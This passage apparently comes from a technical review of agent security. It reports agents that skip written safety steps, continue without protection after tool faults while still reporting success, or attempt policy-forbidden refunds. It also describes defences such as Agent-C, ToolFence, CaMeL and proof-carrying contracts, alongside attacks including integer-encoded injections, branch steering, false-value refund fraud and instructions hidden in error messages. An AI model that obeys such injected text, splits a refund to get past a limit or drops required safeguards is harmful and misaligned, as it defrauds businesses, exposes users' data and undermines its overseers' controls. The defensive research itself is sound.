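|---|---|---|
| A boolean | 2 | 1 |
| An integer from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| A category of bug | 52 | 5.7 |
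| An hourly slot in a week of nine-hour days | 63 | 6.0 |
| A 64-bit integer | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64 |
| 100 characters of English text | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 |

Costa and colleagues use the same idea to rank types, with booleans lowest, then lists of choices, then strings. A security policy can accept a boolean from an untrusted source where it would block a string.

The amount of information that can get through also depends on the number of values, because k values with n options each carry up to k × log₂(n) bits. The list 105, 103, 110, 111, 114, 101 contains only integers, but in ASCII, the standard numbering of characters, it spells "ignore". A longer list can spell a whole instruction, even if each integer is small. Two scores from 0 to 10 have 121 combinations, more than the 95 printable ASCII characters, so 400 scores are enough to encode a 200-character sentence.

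A long enough integer can encode any text in its digits, including a command. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't contain a command because a command needs free text. Their argument is convincing for a score from 0 to 10, but their definition admits any whole number. A model would have to decode the number and then treat the result as an instruction, which is less likely than obeying plain English, but the integer type doesn't prevent it. The host should therefore limit the range of each number and the length of each list.

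The host can sometimes further reduce the information a list can carry. The order of the proposed meeting times and any repeats don't matter, so the host can sort the list and remove duplicates. The list then carries at most 63 bits, one for each slot, which is less than ten characters of ordinary text. Similarly, if code computes the review medians before the privileged model sees any scores, a thousand reviews can pass no more data to the model than ten can.

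### False values in permitted calls

The zeros in the results table are less informative than they look, because the attacks were fixed texts written for an agent that can both read them and carry them out, and the defended versions have no such agent. A better attack on the new design would tell the quarantined model to return a particular false value. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception, which they treat as arguably distinct from prompt injection.

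How much harm a false value can do depends on what it controls. False meeting times mostly waste the agent's time. The other party can also propose every slot in the week to learn when the user is busy, but the task itself more or less permits that. Refunds are more sensitive. Suppose the host asks the quarantined model whether the courier's remark reports damage, and the assistant refunds the lamp if the answer is `true`. Anyone who can write the remark can then obtain a 2,400-cent refund by falsely reporting damage. Every value has the right type and the refund is within the limit, so the host can catch the fraud only by checking the claim against something the attacker didn't write.

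*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) demonstrates a similar attack on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A privileged model writes a complete plan before any model sees the screen, with branches for whatever may appear there. While the plan runs, a quarantined model answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and returns the coordinates of the button to click. The attacker disguises an advertisement as a cookie banner, so the agent follows the plan's normal branch for cookie banners and clicks the advertisement, which opens the attacker's website. The coordinates are only two integers, but they select what the agent clicks, just as an order number selects an order.

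Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Their design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can't change which calls the plan contains or the conditions for making them. It doesn't guarantee data-flow security, which would prevent untrusted data from manipulating the arguments or the values that decide between branches. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) also classifies the attack as a violation of data-flow integrity, because it uses a plan the user approved to reach an outcome the user never authorised. Jacob and colleagues constrain their agents somewhat less, since the privileged model has no fixed plan and chooses each call after seeing the values.

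In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) present a system that hides the untrusted parts of a web page and lets the privileged model send typed questions about them. They describe an attack on agents that have to pick one item from several, in which the attacker writes one item so that the quarantined model wrongly identifies it as the one the user wants. To detect this, they suggest asking about all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

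The protection also covers only the text that the developer has marked as untrusted. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent treats reviews as untrusted, but on a marketplace the product descriptions would need marking too, because outside sellers write them. Nikolić and colleagues had a model guess from a page's structure which parts were untrusted. It missed none of the relevant groups of elements on Reddit but about one in ten on GitLab, a site for software projects. A single missed comment field is enough to let instructions through.

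### When the task needs the text

Some questions can't be answered with a number, boolean or fixed choice. On GitLab, Nikolić and colleagues' agents completed most tasks using only these types, but couldn't answer "What new feature is this issue requesting?" because the answer is untrusted text. When the researchers let the quarantined model return a string that the user had approved, the agents completed as many tasks as undefended agents. This relies on the user to spot a malicious string. Willison expected people to click "OK" on such requests as fast as possible, so approval is probably safest when the agent rarely asks for it.

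*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) limits the length of the text instead of its type. At each step, a model that has read the bug report may send the privileged model a hint of up to 100 characters, and a detector blocks hints that look like injections. GPT-5.2 fixed 62.5% of the 232 bugs in the test with these hints, about the same as an undefended agent, and none when the two models could not communicate.

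But 100 characters are enough for a short command. When Hu and colleagues designed attacks specifically for this system, 11 of the 232 runs ended in the malicious action. They reran those 11 cases five times each, and none of the 55 attempts succeeded. The attacks' success therefore appears partly random, but an attacker can also try repeatedly. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. A developer choosing between the two designs has to weigh the bugs that typed values leave unfixed against a small chance that an attacker gets code into the product.

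Opaque variables avoid this choice when the privileged model only has to pass the text on, but the text may come back later. The calendar agent copies the other party's description of the meeting into the user's calendar without reading it. The next time somebody asks for a meeting, the privileged model reads the calendar, and the description may be in it. The host therefore has to remember that this field is untrusted for as long as it exists. (A later section describes a wrapper for classified data that makes a compiler enforce this kind of separation.)

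In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built an agent that keeps such records. It stores each result with a security label and shows the planning model only a description of what the result is. In tests where one request could plant text for a later one, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. When there was no attack, the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because they blocked legitimate plans that used outside data in sensitive calls.

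## Checking argument values, call order and state before each call

Keeping untrusted text away from the model doesn't settle whether the shop should pay a particular refund. So far, customers have logged in before chatting, and refunds have gone to the card that paid for the order. Suppose the shop now lets people chat without logging in, lets the assistant search the shop's email inbox, and adds a parameter to the refund tool for customers whose old card has expired:

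```
verify_identity(email: string, postcode: string)

find_email(query: string)

issue_refund(order_id, amount_cents, reason, pay_to: string)
```

`verify_identity` returns the customer's number if the details match, and `pay_to` specifies the card or account that receives the money. The signature of `issue_refund` can't require that the order belong to this customer, that total refunds on an order not exceed its price, or that the assistant verify the customer's identity first. It also can't exclude an account number that came from a stranger's email.

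### Writing down the missing rules

In the terms of design by contract, these rules are preconditions. For a refund on behalf of customer c, they are:

```
Arguments:  1 ≤ amount ≤ 5000
State:      owner(order) = c
            refunded(order) + amount ≤ price(order)
History:    an earlier verify_identity call returned c
Origin:     pay_to came from the shop's payment records
            or from c's own messages
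```

The host can check the arguments from the call alone. It needs the database to check the state rules, and a log of the conversation's earlier calls to check the history rule. The origin rule requires a record of where each value came from, because an account number looks the same whether the verified customer typed it, which is fine, or a stranger emailed it, which is probably fraud.

Programmers should write the state rules directly into the code behind `issue_refund`, because the rules then apply to every caller. The code has to check and pay in a single step. Otherwise, two requests for 2,400 cents that arrive together could both be checked against a refunded total of 0, and both be paid. History and origin are harder to check there, because the refund code normally has no access to the agent's other calls or to the source of an account number the model used.

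### Agent-C: rules about call order

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks rules about history and state as part of generating a call. Developers write the rules in a small language. Its `before` rule allows one call only if another call came earlier, and it can compare the two calls with each other and with the database. The shop's rule would look roughly like this:

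```
before( issue_refund(order_id = o, amount_cents = a), True,
        v: verify_identity(email = .*),
        output(v) == state(owner(o)) &&
        state(refunded(o)) + a <= state(price(o)) )
```

`True` makes the rule apply to every refund. `output(v)` is the customer number that the earlier verification returned, and `state(...)` runs a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies. Agent-C then handles each call as follows:

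1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, the model has to generate it again.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C runs the `state` functions and adds the call provisionally to its log of the session.
3. Agent-C translates the log and the rules into a logical formula, and a program called Z3 tries to determine whether the formula can be true.
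4. If it can, the host runs the call. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call, and the model generates another.

After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message instead. With closed models, Agent-C can't go back to an earlier token because their providers don't reveal all the token probabilities. It has to discard the whole response and prompt the model again.

The rule gives these results when the assistant proposes several refunds in a row:

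| Proposed refund | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cents on the lamp, before verification | Refused | The log contains no `verify_identity` call |
| The same, after verification returned 311 | Runs | Customer 311 owns the order, and 0 + 2,400 ≤ 2,400 |
| The same again | Refused | 2,400 + 2,400 is more than the price |
| 2,400 cents on order 2077 | Refused | Another customer owns it |
| 2,400 cents on the kettle | Runs | Customer 311 owns it, and it cost 3,100 |

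The mistaken refund on the kettle still goes through, because it satisfies every condition in the rule.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, with another model playing the customer. It has 115 tasks in a shop and 50 at an airline. For each setting, they added 17 tasks in which the customer wants something the company's policy forbids. In one, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted this refund, although its instructions included the policy.

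| Model and setting | Tasks completed within policy, without and with Agent-C | Forbidden goals achieved, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5%, 80.5% | 29.4%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0%, 43.5% | 11.8%, 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 71.0%, 73.6% | 3.9%, 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0%, 42.8% | 2.0%, 0% |

The zeros are close to what the design guarantees, since Agent-C never runs a call that breaks its rules. The task completion rates are more informative, because they didn't fall. Part of the increase in completed tasks comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a task that an agent finishes by breaking a rule. Only 17 tasks had forbidden goals, so 29.4% means five tasks. In a separate measurement with an open model, Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

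Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the database between the check and the call. It also doesn't track where argument values come from. A rule can require `pay_to` to match the card on record, but if the shop accepts new accounts, Agent-C has no label to distinguish the customer's own account number from one taken from an email.

### ToolFence: permitted values for each task

ToolFence, the monitor that Li and colleagues built to stop attacks that change only an argument, fixes the permitted values separately for each task. Before the agent starts, an isolated model reads the user's request and the tool declarations that the host has approved, but no untrusted data. It then writes a permit for each call it expects the task to need. (Li and colleagues call these permits capabilities, but they are not object references in Miller's sense.) For "Please refund the lamp in order 1042, it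 arrived broken", the permit could be:

| Part of the permit | Kind of rule | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | Fixed by the request | 1042 |
| `amount_cents` | Derived from the price that `get_order` returns | 2,400, once `get_order` has run |
| `pay_to` | Fixed by the shop's payment records | The card that paid |
| `reason` | Free | Any of the four reasons |
| Number of uses | Fixed | One |

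When the agent proposes a refund, ordinary code compares it with the permit. The kettle refund now fails because 1043 doesn't match 1042, and so does an account number from an email. If `get_order` hasn't run yet, the amount has no source, so ToolFence refuses the call. Tool results can supply values for derived parameters, but they can't create or change a permit.

ToolFence reserves the single use in the same step as the check, so two simultaneous refunds can't both pass. If the payment service confirms that nothing happened, the agent gets the use back. If the outcome is unknown, perhaps because of a timeout, the use stays reserved until someone finds out what happened, so that a second payment can't go through in the meantime.

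The permit controls derived values less tightly, because they only have to appear in the right field of a result from the right tool. If the customer writes "my lamp" without a number, the order number has to come from a lookup, and if that lookup returns both her orders, the permit would again accept the kettle's order number. Once the assistant has looked up both orders, the permit alone could also allow a 3,100-cent refund on the lamp, because `get_order` has returned 3,100 as a price. The shop therefore still needs its state rules.

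Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. With the model Qwen3-max, the share of successful attacks fell on all of them:

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Undefended | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0% |
| ASB | Tool results and the agent's stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Many records, read over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% |

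When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.3% of AgentDojo tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% without it. Keeping the loss this small depends on a reviewer, a second isolated model that can issue a new permit if the original list leaves out a step. In a test with Llama 3.3, removing the reviewer reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence. But the reviewer may also approve a permit that is too broad if attackers spread their instructions over several records, as in AgentLAB, so that a malicious step looks like a necessary part of the job.

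In another test, the researchers collected 285 unauthorised calls and made the permits stricter in stages. Permits that named only the tool let through 89% of these calls. Checking where values came from reduced this to 81%, then checking the stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to under 2%. The last two drops are large partly because the researchers had added many repeated and badly timed calls to the set. ToolFence accepted all 227 legitimate calls.

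The five unauthorised calls that still got through all came from one task, where the user's own request included the attacker's account and described it as belonging to a "new landlord". An origin check can't catch this because the value came from the user.

### CaMeL: values that carry their origin

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, attaches a record of its origin to every value. It builds on Willison's pattern of a privileged and a quarantined model. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted data. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a custom interpreter for the programming language Python then runs the program, tracking where each value came from and which other values it depends on. A program for the lamp might be:

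```
order   = get_order(1042)
email   = find_email("refund for order 1042")
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", email)
issue_refund(1042, order.price_cents, "damaged", account)
```

The interpreter records that 1042 came from the request, that the price came from the order database, and that `account` depends on an email. At the last line, it runs the shop's policy for `issue_refund`, which accepts `pay_to` only from the payment records or the verified customer, so it blocks the call even if the account number is right. According to *SPA*, CaMeL's records also list who may receive each value, so a policy for `send_message` could stop the assistant from sending one customer's details to another.

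*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives a general form for such policies. Let ℓ be the label on the context in which the model decided to make the call, and ℓᵢ the label on argument i. The policy sets a limit for each, and the call may run only if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i,

where ⊑ means "at or below the limit", with trusted data at the bottom of the scale and untrusted data above it. The condition on ℓ covers agents that issue a refund only if an email mentions damage. All the arguments may then be trustworthy, but a stranger's email still determines whether the shop pays.

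Estimates of how much useful work CaMeL allows vary widely. *ConfGuard* (2026) gives a figure of 77% of AgentDojo tasks, while Li and colleagues measured 43.1% with Qwen3-max. For banking tasks, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports 37.5% with the policies switched on and about twice that with them off. These three figures aren't comparable because the tests used different models and tasks, but the banking result suggests that the policies themselves can greatly reduce the number of tasks completed. On 200 AgentDojo cases, Li and colleagues also found that CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.6 times as long. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against either system in their tests.

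CaMeL can also lose track of where data came from when the data leaves its interpreter. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, when a program fails and the model writes a new one, the new run starts with clean labels, even though the model has just read error messages from the old run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a similar gap between agents, where one agent copies a value from a tool result into its written instructions to another, and the second agent's privileged model reads the value as ordinary text. The proposed fix passes such values separately, so that the second model never sees their content.

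The host can check some policies before a program starts. By examining only the plan, *CaMeLoT* (2026) covers 22 of the 28 policies written for CaMeL's AgentDojo tests, including one that requires a new bank password to come from a trusted source. Many of the others depend on facts known only while the program runs, such as who is allowed to read a file.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts: a proof with every call

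All three systems so far require someone to work out which calls are safe and write rules that permit only those. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that people write down only what must stay true, and that the agent prove, for each call, that the call will keep it true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

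Suppose the shop's contract C requires that `refunded(o) ≤ price(o)` for every order o. The shop also supplies a model D of each tool, which lists every state that may occur during a call. For a refund of a cents on order o, D allows the refunded total either to stay the same or to rise by a. The Airlock then derives the statement that the agent has to prove:

```
For every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see:
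    D allows at least one state s′, and
    every s′ that D allows satisfies C.
```

Without the requirement for at least one state, a call for which D listed no outcomes would pass the check, because "every outcome satisfies C" would automatically be true of it.

The agent can see that the lamp's price is 2,400 and its refunded total is 0. A first refund can only leave the total at 0 or raise it to 2,400. Neither exceeds the price, so the proof takes two comparisons. A second refund could raise the total to 4,800, so the statement that the total will not exceed the price is false and cannot be proved.

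If the agent can see the price but not the refunded total, its proof has to cover every total from 0 to 2,400. A total of 500 would rise to 2,900, which is more than the price, so the agent can't prove the refund stays within the limit until it looks up the actual total. If staff can refund the same order by hand while the call runs, D has to include those outcomes too, and the shop may need to lock the order first.

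Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment, including halfway through a call, even if the agent is malicious. In their example, an injected email tells an AI travel agent to send a customer's passport to a false address. The contract allows only the consulate as a recipient, so the call fails even if the Airlock doesn't recognise the email as an attack. The contract can also enforce rules about call history, because its state can include a log of earlier calls.

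The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that D covers everything the tool can do, that the Airlock runs as specified, and that its own steps between calls also follow the contract. If a refund tool ignored `amount_cents` and always paid the full price, D would be wrong and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Ciliberto and colleagues offer the strongest guarantee of the four, but it has the least experimental evidence. They have checked their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They leave practical testing to later work, so they have no data yet on how often agents find the required proofs in time or what resources this takes.

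### Who writes the contract?

All of these systems enforce their rules even when the rules are wrong. Somebody usually complains when a rule is too strict, because it blocks legitimate calls, but when a rule is too loose, nothing fails and the host's logs look normal.

**Rules written by people.** The shop's policy in τ-bench allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The corresponding Agent-C rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text `gift_card`. It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though Kamath and colleagues call it a faithful translation. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as compliant. An error like this affects every customer in the same way, so it's easy to fix once someone finds it.

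Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. They suggest having a model search for outcomes that satisfy the contract but make no sense, and showing these to the parties before they sign.

A model can also translate a written policy into formal rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this for Agent-C, and a small agent using the generated rules completed 42.1% of the shop tasks with no violations, the same as with handwritten rules. The generated rules included some unnecessary checks. The matching result is only modest evidence that the translation was complete, because a missing rule affects the score only if an agent would have broken it in one of the 115 tasks.

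ToolFence uses a model to compile a permit from each user request. These permits can be much narrower than a general policy, which is why they can catch the error in the kettle example. But each permit exists for only one task, so mistakes are scattered across permits. If the model leaves out a step, the agent gets stuck or the reviewer has to intervene. If it marks `pay_to` as free when it should be fixed, nobody is likely to notice until money goes missing. The shop could look for such mistakes by storing the permits and comparing a sample with the original requests.

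**Rules learned from documentation and past runs.** Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, had models infer a contract for each of 100 synthetic tools. Each contract lists the facts the tool needs, the facts it produces and the tool's level of risk. The host uses the contracts to decide which tools to show the agent at each step, but not to check a call's arguments.

Contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation alone showed the agent the tool it needed in 84.1% of 283 steps. In 7.8% of steps they hid every tool, which would visibly stop the agent. In the remaining 8.1% they showed only a wrong tool, which is easier to miss. A typical cause was a calendar search documented as returning a list of events, when the next tool needed the identifier of one event. Adding records of past runs to the documentation raised the share of steps showing the needed tool to 100%. On 102 full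 tasks, agents using these improved contracts succeeded 98.0% of the time, compared with 99.0% with hand-written contracts and 77.5% with all 100 tools visible.

These results are probably optimistic, because the past runs were mostly correct solutions from the same benchmark. Another limitation is that successful runs show what a tool does but not when it should refuse a call. If the shop's staff have always paid refunds to whatever account the customer named, a contract learned from their records would contain no rule about accounts. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review learned contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share things.

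### What a monitor can enforce

A host that checks calls one by one can enforce only some kinds of rule. Schneider worked out the limits for general software in 2000. He considered a monitor that observes a program as it runs, has no information about what the program will do next, and can intervene only by stopping it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) explains that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation could satisfy the rule.

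"Never refund more than the price" is a safety property, because one particular refund breaks it and the monitor can stop the program just before. "Every approved refund is eventually paid" is not, because at any moment the payment might still come. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write rules of this second type for agents in temporal logic:

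G(approved → F paid)

G means "always" and F means "at some later point". After an approval, the system treats the rule as pending. If the session ends without a payment, the system records a violation, but by then there is no call left to block.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than stop the program. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes a hierarchy of monitors that can stop a run, suppress single actions, insert new ones, or both suppress and insert. According to *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), monitors of the last type can also enforce some rules that require something to happen eventually. In the shop, the host could pay an approved refund itself if the model ends the conversation without paying it.

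The shop could also set a deadline, such as "Pay within 24 hours". This is a safety property, because a late payment breaks it at a definite time. Ciliberto and colleagues use deadlines this way. If the agent misses the deadline, the Airlock ends the contract and returns the client's deposit.

The monitor can't control some events. If a staff member refunds an order by hand, the host may detect the refund from the records but can't prevent it. It can only take the new total into account before the agent's next call.

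### Why undecidability doesn't rule out checking calls

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, prove that no procedure can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. They conclude that static access control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents. Their proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can answer:

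1. Suppose a perfect verifier V exists, which labels every agent safe or unsafe.
2. Take any program M and any input w. Build an agent that ignores all outside instructions, simulates M on w, and makes a forbidden call to delete all files if M finishes.
3. Give this agent to V. It is unsafe exactly when M finishes on w.
4. V would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so V can't exist.

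The proof is about predicting an agent's behaviour, which a host that checks each call doesn't need to do. Suppose a host runs the agent from step 2. If M never finishes, the agent never makes the forbidden call. If M does finish, the host receives a call to delete all files and refuses it because the permissions don't include it. Either way, the files survive, and the host doesn't have to predict whether M will finish. The theorem does rule out a general test that certifies in advance which agents will never *attempt* a forbidden call.

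Shi, Du and colleagues argue that checking one step at a time also fails, because a harmless command that lists files may prepare for a later one that deletes them. In that example, the host can still allow the listing and refuse the deletion. Their argument is stronger when every call in a harmful sequence is permitted on its own. For example, an agent might read a customer's address with one permitted call and email it to a stranger with another. To stop this, the host needs a rule about earlier calls or where the data came from, and someone must have anticipated the need for that rule.

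They also point out that no program can reliably detect whether a piece of text will divert an agent from its intended purpose, which limits filters that try to recognise prompt injection. The refund rules don't need this detection, because `refunded + 2400 ≤ price` gives the same result whatever the model has read.

The rules can also be too hard to evaluate. Agent-C gives Z3 two minutes and discards the call if Z3 hasn't found the formula satisfiable by then. Proof-Carrying Contracts allow conditions that no program can decide in general, because the Airlock only has to check a finished proof. In both systems, the host may refuse a safe call, but it doesn't run one it couldn't verify.

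## Exceptions and tool errors: what a refused call makes the agent do next

An agent keeps running after a refused call, and the model usually chooses the next step after receiving a sentence or two about the failure. In a Java program, a programmer makes that choice in advance by writing an exception handler.

### A refused refund in Java

Suppose the shop's ordinary software pays refunds with this method:

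```
void payBack(Order order, int cents) {
    try {
        refunds.refund(order, cents);
        mail.send(order.customer(), "We have paid your refund.");
    } catch (NotRefundable e) {
        staffQueue.add(order);
    }
}
```

If `refund` throws `NotRefundable`, Java abandons the rest of `refund`, then the rest of whichever method called it, and so on until it reaches a matching `catch`. Programmers call this *unwinding the stack*, the stack being the list of methods that have started but not finished. Here, Java skips the email and puts the order in a queue for staff. A `catch` clause matches by class, so this one handles `NotRefundable` and its subclasses, and any other exception continues up the stack. If nothing matches, the thread running the code ends.

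Oracle's specification requires that when a program throws an exception, everything it did before the throw stays in effect and the code that would have run next is skipped. If `refund` adds 2,400 to an order's refunded total and the payment service then throws an exception, the records show a refund that the customer never received. Either the handler has to correct the total, or the programmers have to write `refund` so that it changes the total only after the payment succeeds.

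Before exceptions, methods often reported failure by returning a special value such as −1. Oracle notes that callers too often ignored these values. A program that ignores a −1 keeps calculating with a wrong number, whereas an uncaught exception stops the thread.

Java also makes callers acknowledge some exceptions. If `NotRefundable` is a *checked* exception, the program compiles only if `refund` lists it in a `throws` clause and every method that calls `refund` either catches it or lists it too. Oracle describes the listed exceptions as part of the contract between a method's author and its users, which is why a subclass can't add new checked ones. Java exempts unchecked exceptions, such as division by zero, because they can occur almost anywhere and declaring them would clutter every program.

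The compiler checks that a handler exists but not what it does, so it accepts this version:

```
try {
    refunds.refund(order, cents);
} catch (Exception e) {
    log(e);
}
mail.send(order.customer(), "We have paid your refund.");
```

This *catch-all* clause handles `NotRefundable` along with almost every other exception. It writes a line to a log file, and the program then tells the customer that the shop has paid her.

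### Faulty handlers in well-tested systems

Handlers like this have caused serious failures. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines, four of them written in Java. Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost access or data.

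Of these 48 failures, 92% happened because the software detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. The figure for the other failures was only 25%. The handlers in the catastrophic cases had these problems:

| Problem in the handler | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| Caught too many kinds of exception and shut the system down | 8% |
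| Unfinished, with a comment such as "TODO" | 2% |
| Wrong in some other way that any test of the handler would have exposed | 23% |
| Wrong in a complex way | 34% |

In one case, the HBase database was splitting a large table. It deleted the record of the old section before creating the new ones, and then the split threw an exception. The handler only logged the exception, so users lost the data. In another case, a handler written for one specific exception caught all of them, so a brief glitch on a central server shut down every storage machine in the cluster.

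Developers had checked for the error in all but one case, and Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to Java's compiler. Checked exceptions therefore seem to remind developers to handle errors, but they don't make them write good handlers. The study can't show how often handlers fail overall, because nobody files a report when a handler works. Many of the mistakes were easy to find. A simple program that looked for the first three patterns found 121 new bugs in nine systems, along with 379 examples of bad practice.

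### Permission to throw in Scala

Many programmers dislike checked exceptions, and *Safer Exceptions for Scala* (Odersky, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, 2021) identifies inflexibility as the main complaint. A programmer writing a general method that applies a function to every item in a list can't know which exceptions that function may throw, so Java forbids the function to throw checked ones. Programmers get around this by wrapping the exception in an unchecked one and unwrapping it later. No language modelled on Java has copied checked exceptions.

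Their alternative for the language Scala treats throwing as a permission. The statement `throw NotRefundable()` compiles only where the code has a capability of type `CanThrow[NotRefundable]`. Code can get one in two main ways:

- A `try` block with a matching `catch` creates the capability for the code inside it.
- A method can declare `throws NotRefundable`, which makes its callers supply the capability.

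Normally, code can throw an exception only if some caller has a handler ready for it. The general list method needs no changes, because the function passed to it carries the capability. The compiler removes these capabilities before the program runs, so they add no run-time overhead.

The scheme has two gaps. Programmers can import a universal permission, `canThrowAny`, which Odersky and colleagues included to help people convert old code gradually. A function created inside a `try` block can also keep the capability after the block ends and throw when the handler is no longer active. Odersky and colleagues propose to close this second gap with types that record which capabilities a function holds, and the next section describes how such types can confine exceptions in code that agents write. But even a complete version would accept a handler that only logs the error.

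### How a tool failure reaches the model

The Model Context Protocol distinguishes two kinds of error.

| | Protocol error | Tool execution error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Unknown tool, fault in the server | Invalid argument, failed web service, broken business rule |
| Form | An error response in the protocol's message format | An ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true |
| Handled by | The host's code | The model |

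The Model Context Protocol's earlier rules classed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors but "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, so servers handled invalid arguments differently. The proposal SEP-1303, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, classes them all as tool execution errors.

The proposal's example is a flight-booking tool that rejects departure dates in the past. A schema can enforce a date's format but can't check whether the date has passed. When a user gave only a day and month, the code editor Cursor typically sent a date in 2024. The server reported a protocol error, but the model never received the explanation and repeated the same call three times. Model Context Protocol argues that models will correct such mistakes if they can read the error, but presents no measurements. Model Context Protocol (2025) adopted the proposal in its revision of 25 November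 2025.

Converting an exception to text loses information. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to writing servers in TypeScript, explains that the protocol's software catches nearly anything a tool throws and copies the exception's message into the result. If the courier's code throws `ClaimTooLate`, the model receives the message but not the class, so the host can't match on the class as a `catch` clause would. The software also skips the check against the tool's output schema for any result marked as an error. A courier's tool that normally returns one of four fixed statuses can therefore send any text when it fails, including injected instructions. The host should treat error messages as untrusted text, like delivery notes.

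The guide recommends including a hint in the error message. Its sample tool lists the existing notes when the agent requests one that doesn't exist. This is helpful for notes, but an order tool that responded to a wrong order number with a list of valid ones would reveal other customers' orders.

With the error in its input, the model takes over the handler's job. A Java handler is fixed before the program starts, while a model generates its response afterwards and can use every tool on its list. No compiler checks its choice. Suppose the host rejects a refund of 7,500 cents with the message "maximum 5000". The model may:

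- correct the amount to the 2,400 cents that the lamp cost
- request 5,000 cents and then another 2,500
- tell the customer that her 75 dollars are on the way
- write the refund into the database with `run_query`, if it has that tool.

The second response passes the schema both times, and the error message makes this response easier because it contains the limit. Only the rule that total refunds can't exceed the price stops it.

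### Agents that drop a safety step after a fault

Three studies from November 2026 measured what models do in this position. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which an agent had to save a copy of a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. The agents worked from written procedures that included these protective steps, but nothing enforced the steps in the first two experiments.

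Seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba attempted twelve kinds of task. Some runs had no faults, some had a fault at a random point, and the rest had a fault in the protective step. The researchers judged each run by what happened to the files, uploads and queries, and ignored the agent's account.

| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Ran without protection | Lost protection after a fault |
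|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random fault | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Fault in the protective step | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

In 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, the agent still completed the task. A test that checks only whether the agent finished would count these runs as successes.

Even without a fault, the agent skipped the protection in a third of the runs (first row). GPT-4.1 mini never lost protection after a fault, but mainly because it had skipped the step from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with a targeted fault. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted-fault runs. A fault made the problem worse for some models, but the underlying weakness was that the safety step existed only as an instruction.

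A clearer error message didn't help much. In a second experiment with four models and 1,296 runs, the failed step returned a status of failed, incomplete or unknown. Agents lost protection in 43 of 143, 44 of 143 and 48 of 142 runs respectively. In 68 runs, an agent planned to continue without protection after a tool had returned a validly signed digital confirmation that the protective step had not succeeded. Every loss after a fault came from a new response that the model generated after reading about the failure, not from calls it had already planned.

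Ma and colleagues then built a system called ARGUS, which attaches each requirement to the action it protects. The host allows an upload only if it has a valid authorisation for that destination and evidence that the file's current contents have been scanned. This check applies whichever tool the agent uses for the upload. If a backup tool is broken, the agent may use an ordinary copy command instead, provided it copies the file before changing it.

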